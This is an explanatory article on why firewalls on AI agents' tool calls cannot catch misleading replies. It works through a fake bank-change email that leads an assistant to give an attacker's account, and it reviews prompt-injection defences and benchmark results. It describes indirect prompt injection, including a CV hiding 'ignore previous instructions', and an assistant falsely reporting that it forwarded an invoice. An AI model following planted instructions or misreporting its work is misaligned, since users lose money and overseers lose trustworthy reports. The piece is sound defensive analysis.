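# Misleading replies from AI assistants that a firewall on their actions cannot prevent

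## What an assistant does, what it says, and what a firewall checks

An AI assistant, mostly called an "agent" in the technical literature, is a language model that can call tools. It can search a mailbox, open a file or fetch a web page and, if its operator permits, send a message or make a payment. The user types a request, and the assistant makes some tool calls and replies in ordinary prose. Such products are now common. Google's *Search faster and smarter with AI Overviews in Gmail search* (2026) describes a search bar that answers questions about the user's own mail, and one of the sample questions is about invoices. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* (January 2026) describes a daily briefing that puts items such as a bill due tomorrow at the top of the inbox.

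Much of the security work on assistants concerns their actions. An attacker who can put text in front of an assistant may be able to steer it, and an assistant with access to mail and money can then do damage. A common protection is a check outside the model that allows some tool calls and blocks others. This check does not apply to the assistant's reply. If a summary contains a wrong account number and the user pays into that account, the user loses the money even though the assistant made no forbidden call.

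### From request to reply

A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, breaks the cycle into five steps:

1. The developer's application sends the model the user's request, along with a list of available tools.
2. The model returns a tool call, for instance a weather lookup with "Paris" as its argument.
3. The application runs the code behind that tool.
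4. The application sends the tool's output, say a temperature of 25, back to the model together with everything that came before.
5. The model writes a final text for the user or issues more calls, in which case the application goes round again.

A question about the weather may need one round, and a question about a week's mail may need a dozen.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Other software receives the model's request and carries it out, so a check can run between the request and the action. Developers don't always control that step. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search, on its own servers, and several searches can finish before the developer's application receives anything. A check inside the application would come too late for those searches.

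Tool calls are either read-only calls, which fetch information without changing anything, or state-changing calls, which send, pay, delete or edit. According to Anthropic's guide, a model can describe sending an email, but only a tool can send it. An assistant can therefore say "I have sent the email" when no email was sent.

The model also writes the reply. In OpenAI's weather example, the tool returns a number and the model writes a sentence about it. None of the five steps compares the sentence with the number.

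### Indirect prompt injection

Much of what an assistant reads is untrusted content, meaning text that neither the user nor the platform wrote or vouched for. For example, anyone who knows an email address can put text into that mailbox. In indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in untrusted content so that the assistant follows them instead of its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and found that instructions on a web page, invisible to the human visitor, could affect the Bing chatbot in the browser's sidebar when it read the page.

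*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection works. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. In SQL injection, an older attack on databases, text that should have been data also runs as a command, but engineers can prevent this because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model doesn't separate them. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix this. He advises designers to rely more on deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system does, and less on keeping hostile text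 away from the model.

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) uses a version of the now fairly standard CV example, in which the hidden line orders the model to output that this candidate is the best fit. The attacker wants only a sentence in the reply. No email is sent and no record changes, but the employer reads the recommendation and gives the wrong person extra attention. Greshake and colleagues had already listed this kind of result in 2023 as manipulated content, which covered wrong or slanted summaries of documents, emails and search results. They expected the risk to be greater where users cannot easily check the summary, as with long documents or a foreign language.

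### Two devices called firewalls

In network security, a firewall controls traffic between trusted and untrusted systems. Researchers who work on assistants also use the word for two mechanisms at different points in the cycle.

An action firewall stands between the model and its tools and allows or denies each tool call before it runs. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built one whose rules are written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Their firewall sees the proposed tool and its arguments, a snapshot of the relevant records, and a log of earlier events. It allows a call only if

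- at least one permit covers the call,
- every requirement that applies holds,
- no prohibition applies, and
- every relevant rule evaluates without error, so that missing data leads to a denial.

The main example is a shop's assistant that handles an exchange. An attacker has planted an instruction in a tool's output, and the assistant follows it and proposes to bill the price difference to the attacker's gift card. The firewall denies the call because the customer has not confirmed the exchange and the card is not on her account. A planted note that she has already approved does not change the decision, because the firewall never accepts text inside tool outputs as evidence.

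Other designs differ in how they reach the verdict. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) defines the check as a fixed function from an action's type, parameters and context to "allow" or "deny". Ordinary code computes it, so persuasive text cannot influence the function itself. *ActGov* (2026) first reduces the action and its context to a record in a finite format, then tests that record against the policy. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses another language model as the judge. It receives the user's original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the complete arguments and a description of the tool, but not the assistant's reasoning. Such a judge can consider matters that are hard to put into rules, but adversarial text can also mislead it, an objection that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) raises against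 all model-based monitors.

Whatever its design, the firewall judges the calls an assistant makes. The reply is not a call, so the firewall never checks it, and stricter rules about calls would not change that. The designers acknowledge this limit. Sankar and colleagues put harm in the response text outside their firewall's scope. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for enforcing policy at the boundary where an assistant acts, but sets aside how to rid models of hallucination, sycophancy or deceptive behaviour.

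The other device, an input filter, sits between a tool's result and the model and removes suspected instructions before the assistant reads the text. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, call theirs a Tool-Output Firewall. It is a language model that receives the user's task, the arguments of the call and the raw result, and passes on a cleaned version. It did very well against injected commands in standard benchmarks. Their Tool-Input Firewall, despite its name, works on outgoing calls, removing unneeded private data from the arguments. In their procedure, the model's final reply goes to the user without passing through either firewall.

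Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, filter far more strictly. Their assistants negotiate with other companies' agents, for example to book a hotel. A converter turns each incoming message into fixed fields such as price per night or star rating, and ordinary code discards whatever does not fit. This removes flattery and false urgency, but a false price still gets through if it is a number. Abdelnabi and colleagues also concede that nobody can restrict language this way in a general-purpose application such as a search engine, where the model has to read free text. The same limit applies to an assistant that summarises a mailbox.

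An input filter receives the incoming text but usually has no independent record of whether it is true. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls filtering of this kind, which classifies incoming content, "AI firewalling" and reports that it usually doesn't catch the more developed attacks. For these attacks, detecting a malicious input is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

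### An invoice for 4,800 euros

Suppose the owner of a small furniture workshop asks her assistant to summarise the weekend's mail and tell her what she has to pay. The assistant has tools for searching and reading mail, opening attachments, sending and deleting mail, and making payments. An action firewall lets it read anything in her mailbox but blocks every call that changes state unless she confirms it on a separate screen. This policy is cautious, but Sankar and colleagues used a stricter one in one of their experiments, which let the assistant read the customer's own records and public data but allowed no writes.

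Two of the weekend's messages matter. A timber supplier has sent an invoice for 4,800 euros, due on Friday and payable to an account ending in 4417. An attacker has sent a short, polite note from an address that resembles the supplier's, saying that the firm has changed banks and that customers should pay open invoices into an account ending in 9082.

| Tool call | What the tool returns | Firewall's verdict |
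|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox for messages since Friday evening | Nine messages, with senders and subject lines | Allow (read-only) |
| Open the supplier's message | A covering note with an attachment | Allow (read-only) |
| Open the attached invoice | 4,800 euros, due Friday, account ending in 4417 | Allow (read-only) |
| Open the message headed "New bank details" | The claim that the account is now the one ending in 9082 | Allow (read-only) |
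| Open the other seven messages, one call each | Newsletters and a delivery notice, nothing to pay | Allow (read-only) |

The assistant then replies: "You have one bill to pay: 4,800 euros to your timber supplier, due Friday. The account ends in 9082." The owner opens her bank's site, types in the account number and sends the money to the attacker.

The firewall applied its policy correctly, since every call was a read that the owner had asked for. To block the fourth row, it would have had to detect that the message was false before anyone opened it, or refuse all outside mail, which would have made the summary worthless. The payment went through the bank's site, where the assistant's firewall does not operate, and the bank saw its own customer logged in as usual.

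An input filter might have helped, depending on how the attacker wrote the note. The note contains a false statement and a request to customers, much like the request an honest firm sends when it changes banks, and nothing in it is addressed to the assistant. If the attacker had added a line telling the assistant to leave the old account out of any summary, the note would have been an indirect prompt injection, and there would have been an instruction for a filter to find.

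The model also contributed to the misleading reply. It had both account numbers but stated one as fact without giving its source. It could have written that the invoice lists an account ending in 4417 and that a separate message gives a different account for the payment. That would have been accurate and given the owner a reason to phone her supplier.

Letting the assistant make the payment might not have saved her. The firewall would have asked her to confirm a transfer to the account ending in 9082. She would have recognised the number from the reply and confirmed the transfer, and the firewall would then have allowed it. A rule that allows only accounts already on file would stop that transfer, much as it stopped the gift card, but it could not stop a payment that she makes at the bank.

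Text-only harm is harm that a reply causes through what it leads the reader to believe and do, with no forbidden tool call. The owner's loss is an example. The definition excludes attacks that use the assistant's output as a technical channel. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes one against ChatGPT's Mac app, which rendered an invisible image whose web address carried the user's conversation to an attacker's server. The damage came from a network request, which a check on outgoing requests can stop.

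Misleading replies have three sources. The first is planted content, such as the false note already described. The second is summarising errors, which need no attacker. Even without that note in the mailbox, the assistant may write 480 euros for 4,800, or pick up the due date of an older invoice. The third is a false account of the assistant's own work. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to forward the invoice to her bookkeeper, who handles the payments. The firewall denies the call because she never sees the confirmation screen, or perhaps the assistant never makes the call. The assistant still reports the invoice as forwarded, and by Friday the supplier has not been paid.

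## Why a check on actions cannot tell a true reply from a false one

Planted content, summarising errors and false accounts of finished work all get past an action firewall for the same reason, and better rules would not remove it. The argument has four steps:

1. An action firewall decides on a call from the tool, its arguments, the state of the system and the history of earlier calls.
2. Two runs of an assistant can agree in all of these and differ only in the reply.
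3. The firewall then gives both runs the same verdicts, so its verdicts cannot separate a true reply from a false one.
4. People act on replies, so a false reply can do harm without any call for the firewall to deny.

### The argument applied to the invoice

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives pseudocode for a check on an assistant's actions. At each turn in their system, FIDES, the assistant queries the model, calls a tool, or finishes with a reply. FIDES runs a policy check before each tool call but returns the reply without one. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as "inconsequential", but add that a designer for whom this is wrong can move the check so that it covers every kind of turn.

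The firewall's verdict on a call is F(f, x, s, h), where f is the tool, x its arguments, s the state of the system and h the history. The final reply cannot be an input, because the assistant writes it after the last verdict. This is also true of firewalls that use a language model as the judge, though their verdicts may vary from run to run. In a long conversation, an earlier reply may enter the history and make the firewall more likely to block a later call, but the user has already read that reply by then.

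The example of the workshop owner's mailbox illustrates step 2. The assistant made eleven calls: one search, nine messages and one attachment. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same eleven results can lead to different replies. In one run the assistant writes that the account ends in 9082, while in another it mentions both accounts and advises the owner to phone her supplier before she pays.

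Step 3 follows from taking the calls in order. The firewall receives the same inputs for the first call in both runs and allows it, so the histories are still identical when the second call arrives. The same reasoning applies to each call up to the eleventh. Both runs therefore end with eleven permitted reads, and nobody could tell from the firewall's log which reply the owner received. The log also can't show whether the assistant replied truthfully about the invoice it should have forwarded to the bookkeeper. If the firewall denies the call, the assistant may report the denial in one run and success in another, but the log shows one denied call either way.

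A firewall can still affect a reply by limiting what the assistant reads, for instance by blocking it from opening mail from unknown senders. But it does not check what the assistant then writes.

Letting the check read every message along with the reply would not fully solve the problem either. If the supplier really had changed banks and sent the same note, the mailbox, the calls and the reply would be the same as in the fraud, but 9082 would be the right account. To distinguish the two cases, the check would need a fact from outside the mailbox, which the owner would get by phoning.

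Step 4 clearly holds here, because the owner asked for a summary to avoid reading nine messages, and a summary she must check line by line is of little use to her.

### Why designers leave replies out

Several designers state this limit themselves. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a firewall that checks where the values in a tool call came from. It puts attacks whose harm does not pass through a tool call out of scope, such as "misleading the user in the agent's reply". *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) says that injected text can still change which things the assistant looks up, dates and times, and the final answer under its defence.

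Xu and colleagues also apply the limit in their tests, which use AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs ordinary tasks with planted attacks. One attack, in the travel tasks, only requires the assistant to include a sentence in its final answer. It accounts for 20 of the 949 pairs. Xu and colleagues exclude those 20 from their attack success rate and state that CapLite does not defend against them. Costa and colleagues describe what looks like the same attack, in which the planted text tells the model to recommend a particular place as incredibly gorgeous. They don't defend against it either, because it neither changes the assistant's sequence of actions nor leaks confidential data.

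The main reason for the exclusion is that designers can prove things about tool calls. ROPE shows how. Before the task starts, a language model reads the user's request and other trusted input, and chooses a rule for each sensitive argument, such as the recipient of a payment. Some rules fix the value itself or leave it free, and others name the sources from which it may come. There are three kinds of acceptable source:

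- the user's request and the identity that the platform holds for her,
- content from an authenticated sender whom the user named, and
- the user's own protected records, such as a log of completed payments.

When the assistant proposes a state-changing call, ordinary code tests each sensitive argument against its rule. If the rule names sources, the code checks whether the entire value appears in a text from one of them. The firewall blocks the call if any sensitive argument fails.

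Suppose the owner had asked her assistant to pay the invoice from her supplier's address, and the supplier's mail was properly authenticated. That mail contains the account ending in 4417, but the account ending in 9082 appears only in a note from a lookalike address, so ROPE would refuse to pay the latter. Ma and colleagues prove that a value that comes only from text an attacker can write never reaches an argument guarded this way. Rewording the attack does not help, because no model evaluates the wording at that point. The proof assumes that authentication works and that the protected records stay protected.

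CapLite gives a similar guarantee. The model commits to its state-changing calls before it reads any tool result, and every recipient, amount or account in them must equal a value that the user stated or confirmed. Because this test is exact, Xu and colleagues could repeat it on the logs of 25,452 runs. They checked every executed call and found no violation.

Nobody can check a summary in quite this way. A program could look up the digits 9082 and report that they occur only in unauthenticated mail. But the assistant also wrote "You have one bill to pay", a claim about nine messages that appears in none of them. To check it, someone has to read all nine and decide what counts as a bill.

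Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) find, in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, that defences which constrain tool calls give no guarantee against biased judgments. They explain that tool selections and arguments are structured objects, which a designer can separate from untrusted text or trace back to a source. A judgment is different because the untrusted text is the evidence for it. For example, an assistant has to read a paper to review it, and the paper's author may have written in it that leading experts regard it as the best work in the field. If this claim sways the assistant, the review is biased even though the assistant made no unauthorised call.

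They also define the property that is missing. Let J(q, d) be the assistant's judgment on request q after reading data d, and let δ be added text that doesn't change the right answer, such as the boast about leading experts. They call the property judgment integrity and require that

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

for every such δ. No current technique guarantees this, and it would not amount to accuracy even if one did. An assistant that gave every paper the same score would satisfy the equation.

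Leaving replies out is a reasonable way to get a theorem that holds, but it also leaves a gap in the checks on actions, because ROPE and CapLite both trust what the user types. Suppose the owner reads the false reply and then tells her assistant to pay 4,800 euros into the account ending in 9082, giving the full number. CapLite accepts values that the user states, and every ROPE rule that names acceptable sources accepts values from the request. The payment goes to the attacker without violating either guarantee, because the attacker's note is no longer the number's only origin.

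### Treating the reply as one more call

An obvious fix is to treat showing text to the user as a call, with the text as its argument. The firewall then receives the reply, and step 2 no longer holds.

In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) built a system that does this. Before any tool runs, a model writes a complete plan for each request in a small language with six kinds of step. One of them, "display", is the only way to show the user anything, and it has its own policy, as each tool does. When an item breaks the display policy, SPA replaces it with a redaction marker and delivers the rest.

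The policy works on information-flow labels, which are marks that travel with each piece of data. A confidentiality label records how secret the data is, and an integrity label records how far the system trusts its source. When data from two sources goes into a new value, the new value takes the higher secrecy and the lower trust of the two. Girrens and Wang write this as

(c₁, i₁) ⊔ (c₂, i₂) = (c₁ ⊔ c₂, i₁ ⊓ i₂),

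where c stands for confidentiality and i for integrity. Data may flow to a tool or to the display only if the destination may receive data that secret and demands no more trust than the data has.

A summary of a low-integrity email is therefore low-integrity too, even though the model has rewritten the text and may have dropped anything suspicious. Any word of the email could have influenced any word of the summary, and nobody can reliably trace which did. If a summary counted as higher-integrity than its source, an attacker could get text past the policy by having the assistant summarise it. Costa and colleagues describe a version in which the integrity label is the set of people who could have written the data. A summary of nine emails then has all nine senders in its label, including the attacker.

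The reply that gives only 9082 and the reply that advises a phone call come from the same eleven reads, so they have the same label and the policy treats them alike. If the display requires high integrity, the owner sees a redaction marker instead of her summary. If it accepts low integrity, she sees whichever reply the model wrote.

FIDES hides text in a similar way in one of its examples. A user asks about a Paris hotel's reviews and asks the assistant to book a room there if the rating is above 4. The assistant books the room, but the user sees a placeholder instead of the summary of the reviews, because strangers wrote the reviews. Costa and colleagues note that the system could fill in the placeholder if low-integrity text in the reply is acceptable. They also consider showing only text from high-integrity sources, but expect this could make the assistant much less useful.

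Applying strict labels to actions already reduces the number of ordinary tasks an assistant completes. SPA completed 53.0% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with its label checks off and 29.0% with them on. Girrens and Wang attribute the loss mainly to plans that pass outside data to tools that require more trusted input. The figures are therefore weak evidence about the display policy itself, but a mail summary depends on outside data at least as heavily as those plans do.

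Finer labels would work better. If the system authenticated each sender and summarised each message separately, it could show the supplier's invoice and hold back the note from the lookalike address. That would have saved the owner 4,800 euros, which is a good reason to keep labels. But it would have worked because the fraud came from the wrong address. If the attacker had broken into the supplier's real mailbox, the fraudulent note would have had a better label than an honest message from a new customer.

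Costa and colleagues also mention the milder option of showing low-integrity text with a visible mark. The user then has to decide what to believe, so the result depends on how well users judge marked text.

### Replies limited to a few permitted values

Another approach is to restrict the form of a model's answer. In FIDES, a second model with no tools reads the untrusted text and must answer in a prescribed form, such as yes or no, or one item from a fixed list. The system attaches the form to the answer's label, so a policy can treat an untrusted yes or no more leniently than an untrusted paragraph. A yes or no conveys at most one bit, which is too little to contain a working prompt injection.

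Costa and colleagues designed this to protect the assistant's next action, and they left the enforced formats out of the version they tested because most AgentDojo tasks did not need them. Applying the idea to replies would keep out links, flattery and invented detail, but a reply limited to one bit can still be wrong. Suppose the owner's assistant may answer only "4417" or "9082" when she asks where to send the money. The wrong answer costs her 4,800 euros. The size of an answer limits how much an attacker can convey, but the damage depends on what the reader does next. Similarly, one word could mislead someone who asks whether to accept a paper or hire an applicant.

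In the hotel example, the assistant tells the user that the rating is above 4, based on a single "true" that the second model produced from the untrusted reviews. If that value is wrong, the user has a room she did not want, and the assistant has given her a false reason for the booking.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, object to the leniency for small values for a different reason. When a policy lets such a value through, an auditor looking at a particular run cannot tell whether it was the harmless exception the designer intended or a real leak. They prefer exceptions that a programmer has to write out.

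Short answers also aren't useful, because the owner wanted to know what was in her mail. A list of permitted answers written in advance cannot include what she doesn't yet know to ask about.

### Endorsement changes the label

Garby and colleagues call such an exception endorsement, an explicit step that raises the integrity label of a piece of data. In LLMbda, their programming language for assistants, endorsement is a visible instruction, so a reviewer can find every place where untrusted data became trusted. Girrens and Wang suggest endorsement as future work, to recover some of the tasks that SPA refuses. They would allow it only after an explicit check. In Costa and colleagues' example of a possible check, a system might relabel a document as trusted once a prompt-injection classifier has passed it.

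This check would do harm in the case of the false bank note. The note contains no instruction to the assistant, so the classifier would probably pass it. The system would then mark the note as trusted, and a strict display policy would let the assistant show the account ending in 9082, even though the new label doesn't change who owns that account.

An endorsement is only as reliable as the check behind it. If an employee phones the supplier on a known number before endorsing the account, the new label does reflect evidence about the account, but that evidence comes from the call, and the label only records that someone made it.

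Labels record provenance, meaning where a piece of text or a value came from. The noninterference theorem that Garby and colleagues prove for LLMbda is about provenance. It states that if an attacker changes the untrusted inputs, the parts of the result without the untrusted label stay the same. (The precise version allows for random models and for programs that never finish.) They checked the proof by machine, and it covers every program that does not use endorsement. If a program endorses untrusted data, that data can change results marked as trusted, though a second theorem shows the corresponding guarantee about secret data still holds. When nothing has been endorsed, an owner can conclude from the first theorem that a stranger did not influence the parts marked as trusted, but not that the model read her own records correctly.

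Trusted and untrusted sources can both supply true or false information. The table applies to a system that gives outside mail a low integrity label and gives the owner's records and the firewall's own notices a high one.

| Sentence in the reply | What it came from | Integrity label | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The timber invoice is for 4,800 euros." | The supplier's email | Low | Yes |
| "The account ends in 9082." | The attacker's note | Low | No |
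| "Your workshop rent is 1,200 euros." | The owner's lease | High | Yes |
| "Your workshop rent is 120 euros." | The same lease, misread by the model | High | No |
| "I have forwarded the invoice." | The owner's request and the firewall's denial | High | No |

In SPA a model's output takes the label of its input, so a careless summary of a trusted document counts as trusted. This is correct for the label's purpose, because no attacker contributed to the mistake. But a display policy built on integrity labels would show the last two false sentences and, if strict, hide the true sentence about the timber invoice.

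### Images, message bodies and memory

Some outputs are partly text and partly action, and a designer has to decide which check covers them.

When an app automatically loads a remote image, as in the attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, that is an action, and a check on outgoing requests covers it if the app's own requests go through that check. CapLite already applies this principle to tools by checking the web address even in a read-only call, because fetching an address that an attacker chose has an effect in itself. FIDES, as tested, blocks outgoing messages that contain an untrusted link unless the assistant made the call in a trusted context.

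An ordinary link does nothing until the user clicks it. Software can check the link's address, and knowing the link's provenance helps. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants a password-reset link from her mailbox, and FIDES failed to return the right one because it could not distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones. Costa and colleagues suggest returning only links from trusted addresses. But checking the address does not test a claim in the text around the link, such as "Your supplier now takes payment here."

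**The body of a permitted message.** Suppose the owner asks her assistant to email the bookkeeper a summary of the open invoices. The email is a tool call, so the firewall receives its text as an argument and, unlike with a reply, can distinguish two runs whose texts differ. In practice, the rules mostly constrain other arguments. Xu and colleagues state that CapLite fixes the recipient and leaves the body unconstrained. FIDES can require a trusted recipient while allowing the body to draw on untrusted content. A firewall that ignores the body gives the same verdict whatever the body contains, and one that reads it has as much difficulty telling true from false as it would with a reply. So the firewall can control who receives the message, but if the body gives the account ending in 9082, the bookkeeper is misled just as the owner was. The bookkeeper may have less reason to doubt it than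 the owner did, since the message comes from her employer.

Saving a note to the assistant's memory changes stored data, so it is an action and a firewall can govern it. Girrens and Wang describe a case much like the workshop's. On Monday a user has her assistant save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number, and on Tuesday she tells it to pay the invoice they discussed. SPA stores the number with its low integrity label, and the model that plans Tuesday's work receives only a description of the stored item. SPA then checks the whole plan before any step runs. The number still has its label, so SPA rejects a plan that would pass it to a payment tool that requires trusted input. In ROPE, any value the assistant writes to a record that will later count as trusted must come from the platform or have passed the origin check.

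These rules stop a planted number from becoming a trusted payment detail just because it was stored. They give less protection to a user who asks on Tuesday which account the supplier uses. The assistant answers 9082 from memory, without showing her the odd email that might have made her suspicious. Even without an attacker, a mistake can lead to a wrong payment. If the assistant misreads the lease and saves the rent as 120 euros, SPA stores that figure with the lease's high label. When the owner later asks the assistant to pay the rent, the figure meets the payment tool's integrity requirement, and the landlord receives 120 euros.

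## How much harm remains when forbidden actions are blocked

An action firewall does not check the assistant's reply. To measure how often attackers can exploit this gap, Sankar and colleagues tested their firewall, LeanGuard, against several thousand attacks. The success rate of direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. For attacks that needed only a harmful reply, it fell from 41.0% to 30.2%.

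### What LeanGuard guarantees

LeanGuard's rules can refer to earlier events as well as the current state of the records. A rule can require that something happened just before the call or at some earlier point, or that a condition has held since some event. For example, an airline's assistant may cancel a reservation only after it has looked up the details, and a shop's assistant may exchange an order only once.

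Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. They then gave a machine-checked proof that the program that evaluates the rules always agrees with this definition. Their main theorem is that every call LeanGuard allows satisfies the policy, given the evidence about the records and the history. The software runs a call only after LeanGuard allows it, so calls that the policy forbids never take effect.

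The guarantee holds only if the policy states the right rules, the snapshot of the records is accurate, and every call that matters goes through LeanGuard. Here, a language model drafted the rules and people corrected them, so the proof would not detect a mistake in the rules that they overlooked.

With a well-fitted policy, this protection can have little effect on task success. On τ²-bench, a set of ordinary customer-service tasks, unguarded assistants carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, while guarded ones carried out none. When LeanGuard also told the assistant which rule a blocked call had broken, task success was 70.9%, compared with 72.7% without a guard, and that difference could be due to chance.

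### Attackers, victims and judges in DTap

The attacks came from DTap, a test platform that Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*. It simulates more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and a hospital's systems, and has 3,876 attack tasks in 14 domains. An automated attacker refined each attack over up to ten rounds against a stand-in assistant, such as one running on GPT-5.1. The researchers kept the attacks that worked and replayed them unchanged against other assistants.

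In a direct attack, the user tries to use the assistant against somebody else. In one telecom case, the attacker poses as a billing specialist and gets the assistant to reveal a customer's home address. In an indirect attack, the user is honest and a third party plants material in emails, tool descriptions or "skills" (packaged instructions that an assistant loads for a particular job). The workshop owner with the false bank note is the honest user in an indirect attack.

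Indirect attacks are better evidence than direct ones about people misled by their own assistant. In a direct attack, if the attacker talks a shop's assistant into confirming a 90-day refund period that does not exist, the attacker reads the reply first and knows it is false. The likely victim is the shop, if the attacker then demands the refund.

Each DTap attack has its own program that checks whether the attack succeeded. In one example, the attacker plants a forged email thread in which the user seems to have agreed to a payout of $2,500. The program counts the attack as a success only if the PayPal records show a payout of that amount to the attacker's address with the status "completed".

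Chen and colleagues prefer to inspect records because a judgment based on the assistant's output can count attacks that never took effect. Such a judgment can also miss harmful actions. In their travel tests, 36.7% of GPT-5.1's refusals came after it had already made harmful calls, so a judge that read only the refusal would have scored those runs as safe.

But the records do not show whether a reply was true, so for some goals the program has to check the text. In the telecom case, it searches the reply for the customer's address, which is easy because the address is known in advance. A false refund policy is harder to detect because the assistant can word it in many ways. A program that looked only for a payment made by the assistant would record the invoice fraud as a failed attack.

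### What changed when the firewall was on

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, in seven of DTap's 14 domains. Guarded and unguarded runs started from the same state, and the models generated text without random sampling. The policy allowed reads but no writes.

| Outcome | Without LeanGuard | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% (1,622 of 2,802) | 5.9% (163 of 2,747) |
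| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% (762 of 3,410) | 3.8% (126 of 3,304) |
| Successes among attacks scored only on the reply's text | 41.0% (188 of 459) | 30.2% (130 of 430) |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% (2,926 of 5,507) | 12.5% (644 of 5,172) |

The attacks in the third row are also counted in the first two rows and come from customer service and travel. Subtracting them from the totals for those two domains leaves the other attacks there, whose success rate LeanGuard cut from 42.7% (633 of 1,482) to 0.1% (2 of 1,518). Without a guard, the third-row attacks succeeded about as often as the others, but LeanGuard stopped only about a quarter of them.

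LeanGuard never examines a reply, so even that quarter needs an explanation. One plausible reason is that blocking a call changes what the assistant has read and how the conversation continues. Missing results may also contribute. The guarded runs include 29 fewer scored attacks, 18 of them from the largest model. Runs in these domains mostly went unscored because the conversation became too long for the model. If all 29 attacks had succeeded, the guarded rate would be 34.6%, still below 41.0%.

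Under the read-only policy (last row), the assistants completed no ordinary tasks in travel, finance and legal work, because those tasks need writes. Blocking all writes also blocks harmful ones, such as fraudulent bookings, so Sankar and colleagues treat the zero attack rates in such domains as an upper limit on protection. Telecom is a fairer test because its ordinary tasks rarely need writes. There, ordinary task success stayed at about 75%, while the direct attack rate fell from 55.1% to 2.4% and the indirect attack rate from 13.0% to 1.2%.

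### The 289 attacks that still succeeded

With LeanGuard on, 163 direct and 126 indirect attacks succeeded, although LeanGuard allowed no state-changing calls in any of them. In 158 of these attacks, it allowed no calls at all, though the assistant may have tried some. In the other 131, it allowed only read calls.

| Domain | Direct | Indirect | What the attacks achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 115 | 17 | Expensive drug (33), manipulated diagnosis (31), high-cost billing (31), ignored allergy (22), inflated billing code (15) |
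| Customer service | 32 | 42 | Misstated policy (40), abusive message (32), disclosure of personal data (2) |
| Travel | 0 | 58 | Request for unneeded personal data (32), request for payment details (26) |
| Telecom | 16 | 9 | Financial fraud (21), leaked credentials (2), leaked phone number (2) |

Some of these attacks harm people in ways other than misleading them. The six disclosures and leaks harm the person whose data the assistant gives away, even if every word is true. The 32 abusive messages mainly intimidate. In the other 251 cases, the assistant gave false information or a bad recommendation, or asked for something under a false pretext.

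The telecom cases are the closest to the case of the workshop's invoice. Sankar and colleagues give a misreported bill amount as an example of the remaining harm. The assistant reads the customer's bill, which it is allowed to do, and then states the wrong amount.

In the travel cases, by contrast, the assistant asks an honest traveller for passport or card details and gives an invented reason. Travellers expect to supply such details when they book, so many would probably comply. All 58 of these attacks were indirect, so with the customer-service cases included, at least 98 of the 130 successes scored on text alone involved an honest user.

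### Why the medical figures are hard to interpret

Medical attacks account for 132 of the 289 successes, but these runs were flawed because LeanGuard blocked the assistant from registering a patient in every ordinary case and in most attack cases. Most later calls failed because there was no patient on record, and the completion rate for ordinary medical tasks fell from 45.9% to 0.3%.

Under direct attack, three categories fell to zero: excessive tests, needlessly expensive tests and the collection of unnecessary personal data. All three need a tool call. The other five can succeed through the reply, and they kept much of their success:

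- expensive drugs, 37.0%
- high-cost billing, 27.9%
- ignored allergies, 26.4%
- manipulated diagnoses, 25.5%
- inflated billing codes, 21.4%

Without a guard, these five had succeeded in 43.7% to 61.7% of runs.

Under indirect attack, no medical category stayed above 6.8%, and manipulated diagnoses fell from 69.4% to 3.7%. The failed registration is a likelier explanation for this drop than strong protection against false diagnoses. In an indirect attack, the false material reaches the assistant through its tools and the records it reads. An assistant that cannot open a case may never see that material or get as far as a diagnosis. In a direct attack, the user types the malicious request, so it reaches the assistant even if every tool call fails.

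In the six domains other than medicine, blocking forbidden actions cut the success rate of direct attacks from 59.9% to 2.5% and of indirect attacks from 15.4% to 4.5%. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 48 were direct and 109 indirect, so in most of them the user was honest.

### What a near-zero attack success rate means

An attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker reached the goal, as the benchmark defines that goal. It therefore depends on which goals the benchmark includes. Let w be the share of attacks that need only a harmful reply, r_text their success rate, and r_tool the success rate of all the others. The overall rate is

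R = w · r_text + (1 − w) · r_tool.

A firewall that stops every harmful call makes r_tool zero, so R = w · r_text. If the benchmark has few text-only attacks, R will be close to zero no matter how often those attacks succeed.

The 20 text-only pairs that Xu and colleagues excluded make up 2.1% of all pairs in AgentDojo, so a defence that stopped every attack except those 20 would have an attack success rate of 2.1%. If the text-only attacks succeeded at the rate Sankar and colleagues found, the overall rate would be 0.6%. It would be 0% if the defence's designers left the 20 pairs out.

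DTap has more attacks of this kind, at least in the domains that Sankar and colleagues used. With LeanGuard on, the 430 attack runs scored only on text made up 7.1% of all scored attack runs but 45% of the successful ones.

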